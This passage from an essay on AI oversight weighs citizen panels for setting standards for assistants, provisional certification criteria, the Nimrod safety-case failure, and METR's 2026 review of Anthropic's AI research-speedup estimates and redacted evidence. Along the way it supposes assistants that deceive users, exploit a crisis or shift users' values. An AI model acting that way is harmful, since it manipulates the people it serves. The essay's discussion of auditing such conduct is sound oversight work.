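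Random selection alone doesn't protect minorities very well. Suppose 2 percent of adults belong to a community that regards taking in a parent as a religious duty. A panel of 150, the minimum size Birch recommends, would include three of them on average, and would have about a 5 percent chance of including none. Members would hold discussions in groups of 10 to 25. If there were ten groups of 15, three people could reach at most three of them. Birch would let the panel recruit extra members from an affected minority, who would join every group and vote. This might give the woman's father a voice, through other parents in his position.

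The panel's size matters in close votes too. If 55 percent of the public would support a rule, a random panel of 150 has roughly a one-in-ten chance of a majority against it. With 450 members, the chance is between 1 and 2 percent. (These figures assume that discussion doesn't change anyone's mind, which is rather the point of having a panel.)

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why people outside a panel should defer to it. She imagines a panel whose members come to favour compulsory veganism after hearing the arguments, while everyone else, who hasn't heard them, still wants to eat meat. Birch replies that a panel should handle questions where people already agree on the duty and disagree only about how to fulfil it. By that standard, a panel could decide how assistants should warn their users, but not whether daughters must take in their fathers.

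Panels are also slow, and a developer may replace its model before the panel decides. But a panel doesn't have to examine every model, because it can set a criterion that certifiers apply to all of them. Until it does, a certifier can use a provisional criterion with a review date. For example, the certifier could refuse to certify assistants that deceive users or exploit a crisis, and require the rest to present the other side of important personal decisions. The second requirement would expire after a year unless a panel renewed it. Developers would also report their results under the rival criteria, so the evidence would still be useful if the panel chose a different criterion.

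The rules need to state what happens if the panel misses its review date. Developers gain from delay if the requirement then lapses, and objectors gain if it continues. A provisional criterion can also become permanent through habit, as the recommended speeds on American roads did.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI may already have influenced the people on the panel. If assistants have persuaded millions of people that contentment is what matters, a representative panel will tend to prefer the later-self test. Excluding heavy users wouldn't solve this, because everyone else has picked up values from somewhere too, and it would remove the people who know the most about the product. The organisers could instead compare the votes of heavy and light users and publish any difference. A large gap wouldn't show which group was right, but it would be a good reason to bring the review forward.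 Recording people's views now would also give later panels a baseline.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A good criterion is of little use if nobody seriously checks whether a system meets it. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the causes on behalf of the British government. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

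The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to further passages in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from a duct and a modification for in-flight refuelling, and the aircraft would not have been lost.

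Haddon-Cave called the work on the safety case "archaeological." *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* (Human Factors 101) explains that the people preparing it gathered old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for gaps. The Ministry and QinetiQ didn't ask intelligent questions. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) also criticised audits that looked only at the process. So an independent adviser and a completed audit are weak evidence of safety unless someone has tried to prove the safety case wrong.

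A developer with millions of contented users could easily make the "safe anyway" assumption, and may never have an accident to correct it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

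In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "about two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

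The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company compares its current or expected progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

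METR also made its own assessment. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

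Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has merit, because if faster AI development is the danger, publishing information that speeds it up could add to that danger. But a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence that embarrassed it.

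One solution is to show the full evidence to a public body that must keep it secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to subpoena the evidence. A certifier could also make access a condition of approval. METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Anthropic also had the right to veto a separate METR review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but a less cooperative developer might make redactions.

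### Reviewers who agree about the facts

METR's staff did not all agree about how fast Anthropic's models were improving. But they were estimating a quantity, so better data could bring them closer to agreement.

Suppose two reviewers have complete, unredacted access to the trial of the ageing-parents assistant. Both count 600 users who would have objected to the change beforehand and 4 who disown it afterwards. One reports that the assistant failed and the other that it passed, though neither is mistaken about the facts. More disclosure would not resolve their disagreement. A third reviewer could break the tie, but only by adding another opinion about what counts as harm.

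Outside reviewers can still catch a developer that picks its criterion to suit its results. The developer could give them its criterion before the trial begins, and they could check afterwards that it used the same one and also reported the results under the other criteria. A developer may have good commercial reasons to hide how it trains its models, but it would find it much harder to justify hiding how many users regretted changing their minds.
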